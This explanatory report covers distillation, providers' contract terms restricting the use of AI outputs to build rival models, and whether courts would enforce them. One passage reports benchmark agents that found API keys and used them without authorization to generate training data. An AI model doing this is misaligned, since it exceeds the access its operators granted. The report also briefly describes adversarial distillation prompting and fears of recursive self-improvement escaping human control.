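# Restrictions on Using Commercial AI Models to Build Other AI Systems

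## What is being restricted, and how does one model learn from another?

Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence models usually prohibit customers from using them to build competing models. In June 2026 Anthropic went further and limited the help that its Claude Fable 5 model gives with frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems of the day. The contract terms developed mainly to address copying, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, while Anthropic's measure concerns assistance, in which a model helps with the research and engineering that produce a new model.

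### Access through a service and access by download

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and software that uses them to compute which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text. A provider is a company that sells access to a model it runs on its own computers. Customers reach the model through an app, such as a chat website, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and collect answers. Either way, the customer sends a prompt and receives an output, the text or code that the model returns, while the parameters stay with the provider.

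This arrangement lets the provider see what customers do. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, a provider can observe the prompts and answers, the account and its payment details, the network address, and the pattern of requests over time. The provider can also refuse a request or close an account. When a customer buys the same model through a cloud company such as Amazon, the model's developer may see little or nothing, because the requests go to the cloud company.

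*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download, and adds that users can then modify it without restriction. There is no technical restriction, but a licence may still set legal conditions. People who run their own copy send nothing to the developer, so the developer cannot monitor them or cut them off. They can also inspect every number the model computes on the way to an answer, which matters for the mathematics below.

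### Three ways to build one model with another

The most familiar way for one model to learn from another is to train on its outputs. Thinking Machines did this with its first model, Inkling. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the final training phase used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka writes in *Inkling architecture benchmark notes* that Inkling first learned from text written by the open-weight models, and that most of the remaining computation went into reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. If the text had come from Claude or GPT instead of Kimi, this would be the typical target of a competition clause, a contract term that forbids using a service or its outputs to develop competing models or products.

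A developer can also use a commercial model as a judge, to remove duplicates and errors from training data or to grade the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning. CNAS points out that checking a sum takes little ability, whereas judging whether someone has translated an entire codebase into another programming language without breaking it takes a very capable model. AI judges are also cheaper than human ones. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that one human judgement of which answer is better costs from one dollar to ten or more, and an AI judgement less than a cent (Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader, sending it tasks with scoring rubrics. A model trained on such grades learns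 from its own attempts and their scores, not by imitating Claude's sentences. A score is still an output, so whether a ban on "training on outputs" covers this practice depends on the wording.

The last way is to use the commercial model as an agent, a system that writes and runs code, reads the result and decides what to do next. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents ten hours on a single processor to improve a small, raw language model. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to raise the score of Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight model from Google, on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. Claude searched the web for training data, wrote the training program, cut the dataset down after a first attempt ran out of time, and fixed an error caused by a missing file. The score rose from 0 to 37.3 percent in nine hours and twenty minutes, for $4.62 in API fees.

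Claude wrote the program that trained Gemma, but Gemma learned from data Claude had downloaded, not from the program itself. A rule against training on Claude's outputs would therefore not apply to this run, and only a rule about the purpose of the work would cover it. Conversely, a safeguard that detects requests about AI research may miss a developer who asks Claude thousands of ordinary questions and keeps the answers as training data.

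A model used for engineering help can end up doing distillation as well. Some agents in the same benchmark had been asked for engineering help, but they found API keys and used them without authorization to generate synthetic training data.

### Recursive self-improvement

Using agents to do AI research, unlike copying a model's answers, raises concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Some researchers hope for this, while others fear that AI would surpass human abilities and humans would lose control of it before anyone could respond.

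An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, comes close to the idea. Karpathy had a coding agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent. As Kahn notes, the agent was adjusting the training code of a different and much simpler model. The agent itself became no more capable. The loop would close only if the improved model took over the agent's job and did it better. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to work this way, and describes the step from 630 lines of code to a frontier company's codebase as "just engineering".

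The agents that Rank and colleagues tested in early 2026 fell short of that. Small models trained by the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent across seven tests, while the developers' own versions of those models averaged 51.1 percent. Agents did beat the developers on some narrow targets, such as calling software functions correctly, where one agent brought Gemma to 89 percent and Google's own version scored 67 percent. Progress was fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored 9.9 percent on the whole benchmark, and Anthropic has released several newer generations since Opus 4.6.

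### Distillation in its original form

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026) traces the technique to work by Bucilua and colleagues in 2006, who had large models generate training data for small ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the name and the standard mathematics in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to compress a large, slow model into one small and fast enough to serve many users.

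"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" starts from the idea that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain information. A network that sorts pictures gives every category a probability. It may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. The label "BMW" alone leaves out these relative probabilities.

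For each category *i* the network computes a raw score *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T*, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution, so that the small probabilities become large enough to influence training. To distil, a developer runs each example through the teacher at a high temperature and records its probabilities *p*. The developer then runs the same example through the student at the same temperature, obtains the student's probabilities *q*, and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this loss:

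$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\alpha\, T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)} \;-\; (1-\alpha)\, \log q_y^{(1)}$$

The sum is large when the student gives a low probability to something the teacher gives a high probability. The last term is the ordinary penalty for missing the correct answer *y*, and is omitted when the correct answer is unknown. The weight *α* balances the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with most of the weight on the teacher's term. The factor *T*² compensates for raising the temperature, which shrinks the training signal from the soft probabilities by about the same factor. More recent texts such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) write the teacher's term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The two versions differ by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so the student learns the same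 thing from either.

Hinton and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected a single parameter, the small network still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities for other digits, which show, for instance, which 2s look a little like 3s.

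### Distillation through a commercial interface

In a language model, the categories are the tokens of its vocabulary, and the same calculation can be done at every position in a text. It requires the teacher's probability for every possible token. Commercial interfaces do not normally provide all of these probabilities, though some have provided a few. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returned the probabilities of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. Lambert notes that matching probabilities token by token requires both models to divide text into tokens in the same way, so even complete probabilities would be awkward to use across companies.

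What remains is to train on the text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked this out for machine translation, and *SODA* (2026) treats it as the practical reality for anyone distilling from GPT-5 or Claude. The developer gathers prompts, sends them to the teacher, stores the answers, usually throws out the bad ones, and trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time:

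$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log q(y_j \mid x,\, y_{<j})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ to *y*ⱼ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and *q* is the probability the student gives to each token after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers use the same loss to fine-tune a model on text that people have written. The procedure does not access the teacher's internals. Karim (2026) explains to a general audience in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that distillation copies no files, source code or weights.

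An invented example with a three-word vocabulary shows what the text leaves out. The prompt is "She is allergic to her", and the teacher assigns these probabilities to the next word. Student A assigns the same probabilities as the teacher, while student B swaps those for "dog" and "piano".

| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| dog | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
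| piano | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Loss if the teacher's probabilities are visible (*T* = 1) | | 0.65 | 1.60 |
| Loss if only the word "cat" is visible | | 0.36 | 0.36 |

When the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, student B's mistake is obvious and training corrects it. If the developer sees only the word "cat", the two students look equally good. Worse, training on that single answer pushes a student towards a certainty that the teacher does not have, because the text loss keeps falling as the student's probability for "cat" approaches 1.

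Repeating the request gives the customer a better picture of the teacher's probabilities. Over a hundred requests, the teacher would answer "cat" about 70 times and "dog" about 29 times, and Kim and Rush point out that the average loss over such samples estimates the loss for the full distribution. But the customer pays for every request, and rare answers can take many requests to appear. There is a 37 percent chance that "piano" never comes up in a hundred tries. Longer answers make the distribution much harder to estimate, because even with three words to choose from, a ten-word answer has 59,049 possible versions. In Kim and Rush's German–English experiments, the single translation they took from the teacher accounted for, on average, 1.3 percent of the teacher's total probability.

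Training on text works better than one would expect from these figures, partly because an answer of a thousand tokens gives the student a thousand predictions to learn from. Kim and Rush found that training on text worked better for English-to-German translation than matching the teacher's probabilities word by word.

### Why reasoning traces are valuable

Many current models write out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's API documentation page *Thinking* uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The working is 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21. A student trained only on the answer gets one fact about one pair of numbers, while a student trained on the working gets an example of a procedure that works for any pair. Likewise, a finished proof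 or long program shows little of the checking and backtracking that led to it. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that without the reasoning the data would be very hard to train on.

Providers have therefore stopped showing their models' full reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Under Anthropic's current documentation, no setting gives access to the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and several of the newest Claude models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer if asked. Google made a similar change to its Gemini models, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, suggests that fear of distillation was the likely reason.

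Developers who want reasoning traces can try to get them by prompting the model. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result is a reconstruction, which may not match the reasoning that produced the answer. Open-weight teachers avoid this problem because anyone who runs one can see the whole trace. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on traces from its own reasoning model, R1.

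Traces mostly get a student model started. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) explains that they give the student enough skill to solve some problems, and reinforcement learning then trains it on its own attempts.

### Why companies distil their own models

AI companies routinely distil their own models. The original reason, which still applies, is that a small student costs less to run and answers faster. Google's technical report on Gemma 3 describes training it to imitate a larger teacher. Hugging Face describes a newer use that many leading developers took up in 2026. A model trained by reinforcement learning on one skill after another tends to lose the earlier ones, so the developer trains separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then distils them all into one student. The student generates text and the specialists score every token. DeepSeek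 used this method for DeepSeek-V4, and Nvidia used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The teacher can even be the same model with a hint added to its prompt, as with Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor. All of these developers hold the teacher's weights, so they can use its full probabilities, which an outside customer never sees.

Distillation is so common that companies objecting to its use on their models need a separate term for the uses they oppose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body for frontier developers, calls distillation "authorized" when it happens inside a company or under an open model's permissive licence. It reserves "adversarial" for covert or indirect access, often in breach of the teacher's terms, and acknowledges that each method it lists also has benign uses. CNAS's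 definition instead requires unauthorized access on behalf of a foreign adversary or an entity under that adversary's jurisdiction, so an American start-up that secretly trained on Claude's answers could meet the Forum's definition but not CNAS's. Beren, whose own company also distils from other models, rejects the moral contrast between Western laboratories, which pay human experts to write down their reasoning and train on that, and Chinese ones, which take the cheaper course of learning from the resulting models.

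## What do the providers' terms forbid and allow?

A customer who signs up for a commercial model accepts the provider's terms of service. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, all include a competition clause that forbids customers from training a rival chatbot on the model's answers. The wording of these clauses varies, and small differences determine whether a clause covers products as well as models, or engineering help as well as copied text.

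### The clauses compared

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January 2026, forbid individuals to use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban. OpenAI's separate agreement for businesses, in its May 2025 version, forbids them to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, with two exceptions. A business may use outputs to train models that mainly sort or organize data, as long as it keeps those models to itself. It may also use outputs to customize OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

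Anthropic's terms restrict building competing products as well as AI models. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, forbid using Claude to develop "any products or services that compete with our Services", including developing or training AI models. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which take effect when a business first accepts them or uses the service, forbid the business to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models".

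The 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids developers from using the service to develop models that compete with it. *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a 2026 summary by ConductAtlas, a company that tracks changes in online contracts, lists the same prohibition. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Competing AI Development* quotes a clause from xAI's terms, as updated on 5 May 2026, that covers "models or services that compete with xAI" and "distilling model data". The other three companies' competition clauses do not use the word "distilling".

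| Terms | Training on outputs | Building a competing product | Reverse engineering | Helping others do these things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals (January 2026) | Forbidden for competing models | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden for reverse engineering only |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | Forbidden for competing models, with exceptions | Not covered | Forbidden | A business must not let its own users do them |
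| Anthropic, individuals (October 2025) | Forbidden for competing models, perhaps for all models | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Anthropic, businesses (no fixed date) | Forbidden for competing models | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Google, Gemini API (2025 wording) | Forbidden for competing models | Not covered | Forbidden | Not in these terms |
| xAI, competition clause only (May 2026) | Forbidden for competing models | Forbidden for services | Not in this clause | Not in this clause |

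Reverse engineering means finding out how a product works by taking it apart or testing it. OpenAI's business agreement defines it to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". In security research, model extraction means building a copy of a model by sending it many questions, which is close to distillation. A business that copied GPT's behaviour for a purpose that did not compete with OpenAI might therefore comply with the competition clause but still break the ban on reverse engineering.

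Other rules prohibit much large-scale copying, whether or not the copier competes with the provider. Both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid individuals to collect answers automatically from their chat apps, and both forbid getting around technical protections. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on the law blog IPKat, treats these rules and the ban on sharing accounts as a single set of contractual protections for Claude.

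Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), effective 12 November 2026, applies to everyone who sends input to Claude, including people who never signed up with Anthropic but use Claude through a cloud company or another firm's product. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a machine-written summary, the policy forbids training on outputs without Anthropic's authorization. The summary is inconsistent about which models the ban covers, referring to "other AI models" in one place and "competing" ones in another.

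A customer who breaks the rules can expect to lose access first. The business contracts differ on damages. Anthropic's contract limits what either side can recover to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, excludes lost profits, and makes no exception for a breach of the competition clause. OpenAI's contract has a similar cap, but lifts it for wilful misconduct and lets OpenAI claim lost profits from a customer that broke the restrictions. Both companies can still ask a court to order the customer to stop.

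### Owning an output without being free to use it

Under the same contracts, customers own what the model writes for them. OpenAI and Anthropic transfer to the customer whatever rights they have in the outputs, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) state that Google won't claim ownership of generated content. A customer can own a text and still have no right to train a model on it, because ownership gives them rights against everyone else but doesn't prevent them from promising the provider to limit how they use it.

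Owning the outputs may give customers few rights. OpenAI and Anthropic both transfer their rights "if any", because it is uncertain whether anyone holds copyright in text that a machine wrote. Anthropic also makes the transfer "subject to" the customer's compliance with its terms, so it could argue that a customer who trained a rival model never received those rights. OpenAI attaches no such condition.

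A contract binds only people who accept it, so someone without an Anthropic account who finds Claude's answers on a public website or in a published dataset has not agreed to Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic and OpenAI may train their own models on an individual's conversations unless that person opts out, but the individual may not use the same conversations to train a competing model. For businesses, Anthropic agrees not to train on their content, and OpenAI agrees not to do so without their explicit consent.

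### What counts as competing

None of these contracts defines "compete". It could mean that customers would buy the new model instead of the provider's, or that the two models can do the same things, and the two tests may give different answers. For example, a bank that trains a small model to answer its employees' questions sells nothing and takes no customers from anyone, but it stops paying for Claude. A model released for free earns nothing but may take many customers.

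The terms also differ in what a model must not compete with. Google names the Gemini API and Google AI Studio as examples. OpenAI's terms for individuals refer to competing with OpenAI as a company, so the restriction widens with every product OpenAI launches, and a model that didn't compete with OpenAI when it was trained might do so a year later. The clauses forbid *developing* a competing model, which suggests that competition is judged at the time of development, but none of them settles this.

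Anthropic's clause for individuals is ambiguous in another way. It follows its ban on competing products with the phrase "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". On a narrow reading, this covers only models that are competing products, so other models are allowed. On a broad reading, training any model counts as competing, so even a spam filter is forbidden. The clause for businesses avoids this ambiguity by repeating the word "competing" before "AI models".

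Anthropic's commercial terms raise a different difficulty because their ban on competition covers products. Claude writes, translates, summarizes, searches and programs, so most software built on it overlaps with something Anthropic already offers. Yet the same terms allow businesses to use Claude to power products for their own customers. The ban must therefore be narrower than its broadest reading, but the wording doesn't make clear how much narrower. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. Anthropic tries to prevent this by stating in the terms that neither side counts as the drafter.

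As written, the providers' terms forbid more than training a competing model on a commercial model's output. OpenAI and xAI forbid using output to *develop* a competing model, so the ban also applies to a developer who uses the commercial model to judge outputs or write code for that work. Google forbids using its service to develop competing models, which has the same effect, and Anthropic's ban on building competing products is at least as wide.

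Large customers may be able to avoid these questions by negotiating. Anthropic can approve exceptions, and in OpenAI's business agreement an individually signed order form takes priority over the standard text.

### Anthropic's help article

Anthropic explains the rule most fully in an undated help article, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, but its statements there are hard to reconcile. Near the top, Anthropic prohibits customers from using its services to train or develop AI models without written permission. Further down, it allows them to train models that do not compete with its own, such as tools for sentiment analysis, content categorization, summarization, information extraction, semantic search and anomaly detection. It then lists prohibited uses, including general-purpose chatbots, models for open-ended text generation, the reverse engineering of training methods, and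 "using Outputs as training targets for models".

A training target is the answer that a model learns to give. To train a sentiment classifier, a developer shows it a review such as "The zip broke after a week" with the target "negative", and adjusts the classifier's parameters until it produces that label. If Claude supplied the label, Claude's output is the training target. The same is true if a summarizer learns from summaries Claude wrote. If its terms are read literally, Anthropic therefore forbids the most obvious way of doing what it has just allowed.

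A plausible way to reconcile the two statements is to read the prohibited uses as examples of the sentence that introduces them, which covers only models that compete with Anthropic's. On that reading, Anthropic objects to using Claude's text as a training target only when the model being trained competes with Claude, so the sentiment classifier is not prohibited. The requirement for written permission is also met if the help article itself counts as permission for the tools it lists. A developer could also obey both statements by having Claude write invented reviews and paying people to label them, since Claude's text would then be the input rather than the target, but it is hard to see why Anthropic would want this.

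Summarizers are still a difficult case because they generate text, usually with a small language model, and people pay to use Claude for summarizing, among other things. A cautious business would also note that the help article is not among the documents that Anthropic's commercial terms make part of the contract.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the restriction. The first is safety, because a model trained on Claude's outputs will lack Claude's safety measures and Anthropic cannot see how people use it. The second is commercial, because customers who train competing models use Anthropic's infrastructure and investment to do so. In October, Anthropic made the safety argument more forcefully in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), alleging that companies had released distilled models near the frontier without matching safeguards, and that such models could do serious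 harm in biology and cybersecurity.

A student model trained to imitate Claude will learn to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data include refusals, and the developer chooses those data. Imitation cannot reproduce Claude's other protections, such as the filters that screen requests and the staff who investigate suspicious accounts, because they are not in the text of Claude's answers.

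The safety reason is therefore serious, but the commercial reason better matches what the rule forbids. In many ordinary cases both reasons support the same result, because a search tool can do less damage than a general chatbot. However, a rival chatbot breaks the rule even with excellent safeguards, and a model with no safeguards does not break it if it competes with nothing.

### Open-weight licences

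Developers release open-weight models under a licence instead of terms of service, and some also use the licence to control how outputs are used. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* surveyed 30 developers in 2024, 12 of which had released the weights of their main models. Alibaba's licence for Qwen-VL, an image and text model, banned "model scraping", a common name for training on another model's outputs. It also excluded companies with over 100 million users.

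Meta's licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and models derived from it. Meta dropped this ban a year later with Llama 3.1. Developers could then train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distributed such a model, its name had to begin with "Llama".

DeepSeek went further in January 2025. It released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and stated that users may distil R1 to train other language models. A developer may therefore train a rival model on R1's reasoning traces, while Anthropic's terms would forbid doing the same with Claude's.

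Developers can hardly police a ban in an open-weight licence. Klyman argues that such restrictions can still discourage people, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even if nobody enforces it.

### How the clauses changed

By March 2023, both a narrow and a broad version of the rule existed. In terms dated 14 March, OpenAI (2023) barred customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and it has hardly changed that wording since. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), dated the same day, barred the development of any "machine learning models or related technology", whether or not they competed with Google.

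Google then moved towards OpenAI's version for its developers and business customers. In May 2023, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* prohibited only models that compete with the Google Cloud Platform. By September, the ban covered models competing with any service or software under the customer's agreement. In March 2024, Google limited the Gemini API rule to models competing with the Gemini API or Google AI Studio. In May, it changed the rule to name those two products only as examples and banned extracting or replicating the underlying models. The 2025 wording adds reverse engineering and the underlying data to that ban. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* lists 15 earlier versions between May 2023 and October 2025, so anyone judging an old project has to find the version that applied at the time. Google's general consumer terms still contain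 the broad rule. As ConductAtlas points out, they forbid using AI-generated content from Google's services to develop machine-learning models but don't define precisely which content that covers.

OpenAI's exception for classifiers is nearly as old as its ban and appears in its *Business terms* (2023), from August of that year. Anthropic's early usage policy forbade customers to use prompts and results to train an AI model, with no exception. Klyman found similar bans at Adobe, Aleph Alpha and Perplexity. Anthropic's consumer terms had a competition clause by February 2024, and by May 2025 the clause also covered reselling. Over these years the companies became more tolerant of small, specialized models and listed more methods for copying large ones.

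### Five cases

Suppose a retailer has Claude label 50,000 customer reviews as positive or negative, then trains a sentiment classifier on the labels. Anthropic's help article lists this use as permitted, and the commercial terms allow it because the classifier does not compete with Claude. An employee who did the same through a personal account would be more likely to break the terms, since the consumer clause may cover all models and using a program to feed reviews into the chat app would violate the rule on automated access. If the retailer used GPT instead, OpenAI's exception would clearly cover this use as long as the classifier stayed in-house. If the retailer sold the classifier to other shops, the exception would no longer apply, and permission would depend on whether a sentiment classifier competes with OpenAI.

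A developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model on 100,000 of Claude's answers and publishes it as a free general chatbot is in a much worse position. The model is a general-purpose chatbot, writes open-ended text and has Claude's outputs as its training targets, so it matches three of the four prohibited uses in the help article. People who can use a free chatbot have less reason to pay for Claude, which weakens any argument that a free model competes with nobody. OpenAI, Google and xAI would have much the same objection if the answers came from their models. There would be no breach if the developer used R1's answers instead, but the licence of the model being fine-tuned would still apply.

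Cases where a coding agent writes the training script, as Claude did for Gemma, are harder to judge. As worded, all four companies' terms forbid customers from using the service or its output to develop a competing model, even if that model never trains on the agent's text. The business terms would allow the same script to train a fraud detector. The contracts set no minimum amount of help, so on a literal reading, an engineer at a rival AI company who asks Claude to fix one bug in a chatbot's training code is using it to build a competing product. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also limited some of this help through the model itself.

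Academics who publish a dataset of Claude's answers do not break the competition clause by publishing it, because a dataset is not a competing model. But Anthropic also forbids businesses to support a third party's attempt to train a competing model, and forbids individuals to help another person do so. If the researchers know that a chatbot company is waiting for the data, this ban probably covers them. It is much less clear that posting the file on a public website "supports" strangers whose plans they do not know. OpenAI's terms for individuals forbid assistance only with reverse engineering, so they restrict the researchers less. None of these clauses exempts research. A stranger who downloads the file without ever having accepted the provider's terms has not broken a contract, though the provider may have other legal claims.

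The last customer is a start-up that sells a coding assistant. It trains no model, and its software sends programmers' requests to Claude through the API and displays the answers. OpenAI's and Google's competition clauses cover only competing models, so they would not affect a similar product built on those companies' models. But Anthropic forbids competing products, and it has its own coding agent, Claude Code. The start-up can point out that the commercial terms let businesses build products on Claude, and that the help article allows them to use outputs to power features in those products. However, the permission in the terms is subject to the restrictions, so Anthropic could cite the terms as grounds for suspending the account. xAI's ban on competing services creates a similar risk. If the start-up later trains its own coding model on Claude's answers to cut costs, its position becomes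 far weaker, because it would be training a model to replace Claude in a product that already competes with Claude Code.

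## Would a court enforce these terms?

A provider can close an account that breaks its terms without going to court. It has to sue if it wants money or wants the customer to stop using a model the customer has already trained. Searches up to early December 2026 found no lawsuit by a provider against a company for distilling its model, though they could have missed a little-publicized case. Henderson and Lemley (2024) knew of none two years earlier. They wrote in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers had suspended accounts but had never asked a court for damages or an order against a user.

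Anyone predicting the outcome of such a suit therefore has to reason from cases about other things, such as phone listings, song lyrics and insurance quotes. Those cases suggest that how a distiller obtained the answers will matter more than the training itself. Variant, which reaches this conclusion in *License to Distill*, is an investment firm that favours distillation as a counterweight to the largest laboratories, but Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, likewise finds that distillers most clearly break the law when they unlawfully get around a provider's safeguards.

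### Copyright

In the United States, a company that sues for copyright infringement must show that it owns a copyright and that the defendant copied something the copyright protects. A provider probably couldn't show that it owns copyright in its model's outputs, because the US Copyright Office recognizes only human authors. Henderson and Lemley cite an example from the Office's 2023 guidance, in which someone asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. Nobody holds copyright in the poem, because the model determines its rhymes, wording and structure. People can own copyright in what they write around a model's text or in how they rearrange it, so the customer is more likely than the provider to own a copyright.

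Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo disagree. In a 2019 article, which Variant calls the strongest counterargument, they argued that the people who train a machine or request its output often contribute enough to be authors. Even if a court agreed, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms pass any copyright in the output to the customer. Anthropic could invoke the condition it attaches to that transfer, but it would then face copyright misuse, a doctrine under which courts refuse to enforce a copyright that its owner uses to suppress competition. The leading case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), involved a software licence that barred the customer from competing for 99 years.

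A provider might claim instead that the distiller infringed its copyright by copying the model. Copyright probably protects the model's program code, but distillation copies neither the code nor the weights. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that copyright covers weights, because an automated process sets the billions of numbers and copyright excludes processes and methods of operation. Copyright does protect compiled programs, which are also long strings of numbers that few people can read, but Henderson and Lemley distinguish them from weights because a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes a model's weights. A copyright claim over the provider's collection of training data is no stronger. US law protects a collection only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, and a model's answers do not reproduce that selection.

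A developer who trains on a model's outputs copies them into a dataset, but that text probably has no copyright owner. If a court found that it did, the developer would plead fair use, the same defence AI companies use when authors sue them over training data.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act has the same gap, because its ban on bypassing technical locks applies only when the lock protects a copyrighted work. What counts as bypassing a lock may also be in dispute. Variant contrasts two rulings on this point. In 2004, a court in New York found that a competitor had not bypassed a lock by using someone else's valid password. In 2007, a court in California found that a company selling software that defeated Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA probably had.

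### Whether the customer agreed

To win a breach-of-contract claim, the provider must prove that the customer accepted the terms and broke a valid one. To collect damages, it must also prove that the breach caused a loss. Henderson and Lemley argue that such a claim can fail for three reasons: the customer may never have agreed to the terms, copyright law may override the term at issue, and the contract doesn't bind anyone who obtains the outputs second-hand.

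Most US courts hold people to a website's terms if the site gave them conspicuous notice. In 2024, Claude users had to accept terms to create an account, while ChatGPT also had a version that worked without a login and only linked to its terms. Logging in can matter. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), a court rejected Meta's claim that a data company had breached Facebook's and Instagram's terms by collecting their public pages, because the company could reach those pages without an account.

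Henderson and Lemley concede that providers can easily meet the current standard for showing agreement to the terms. Anyone who distils a model at scale through a paid API has almost certainly accepted them. Agreement is harder to establish for open-weight models, because people often repost them with the licence altered or missing.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

The larger obstacle is preemption, the US rule that federal law, here copyright law, can override state law, including contract claims. Copyright law could defeat a contract even when the text it covers has no copyright. The argument is that Congress left such material free for everyone to copy, and a company that could forbid copying through its terms of service would recreate the right Congress withheld.

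The Copyright Act expressly overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the rights to copy and adapt a work. Courts first ask whether the material is of a kind that copyright deals with, such as text or images. They then ask whether the claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying. Material can pass the first test without being protected by copyright, as a federal appeals court held in *Wrench v. Taco Bell* (2001). When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no court had decided whether machine-written text passes the first test, but they expected that it would.

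*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the case that most helps providers. ProCD sold telephone listings on disc, with a licence that prohibited commercial use, and Matthew Zeidenberg put the listings online as a business. Copyright does not protect phone listings, because they are facts, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Chicago, still enforced the licence. It reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, restricts only the people who made it, so the agreement supplies the extra element. On that reasoning almost any contract survives, including a competition clause.

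The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took the opposite approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying the transcriptions through another company and showing them in search results, which reduced visits to its site. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued over its terms of service. The court held that a promise not to copy the lyrics was equivalent to copyright, and dismissed the claim. Henderson and Lemley call this "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation, because a company without a copyright was using its terms to control what others did with the text.

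The resemblance is weaker than they suggest. Google displayed the lyrics to the public, while a distiller trains on the answers and need not show them to anyone. Genius objected to the copying itself, whereas a competition clause restricts what the customer builds. When a coding agent writes a rival's training script, as in the Gemma experiment, the provider's complaint may have nothing to do with copying text. The ruling was also an unpublished order, so it does not bind later courts. But a provider suing over distillation would have to describe how the defendant collected and reused its text, and a New York judge could well treat that as a copyright claim.

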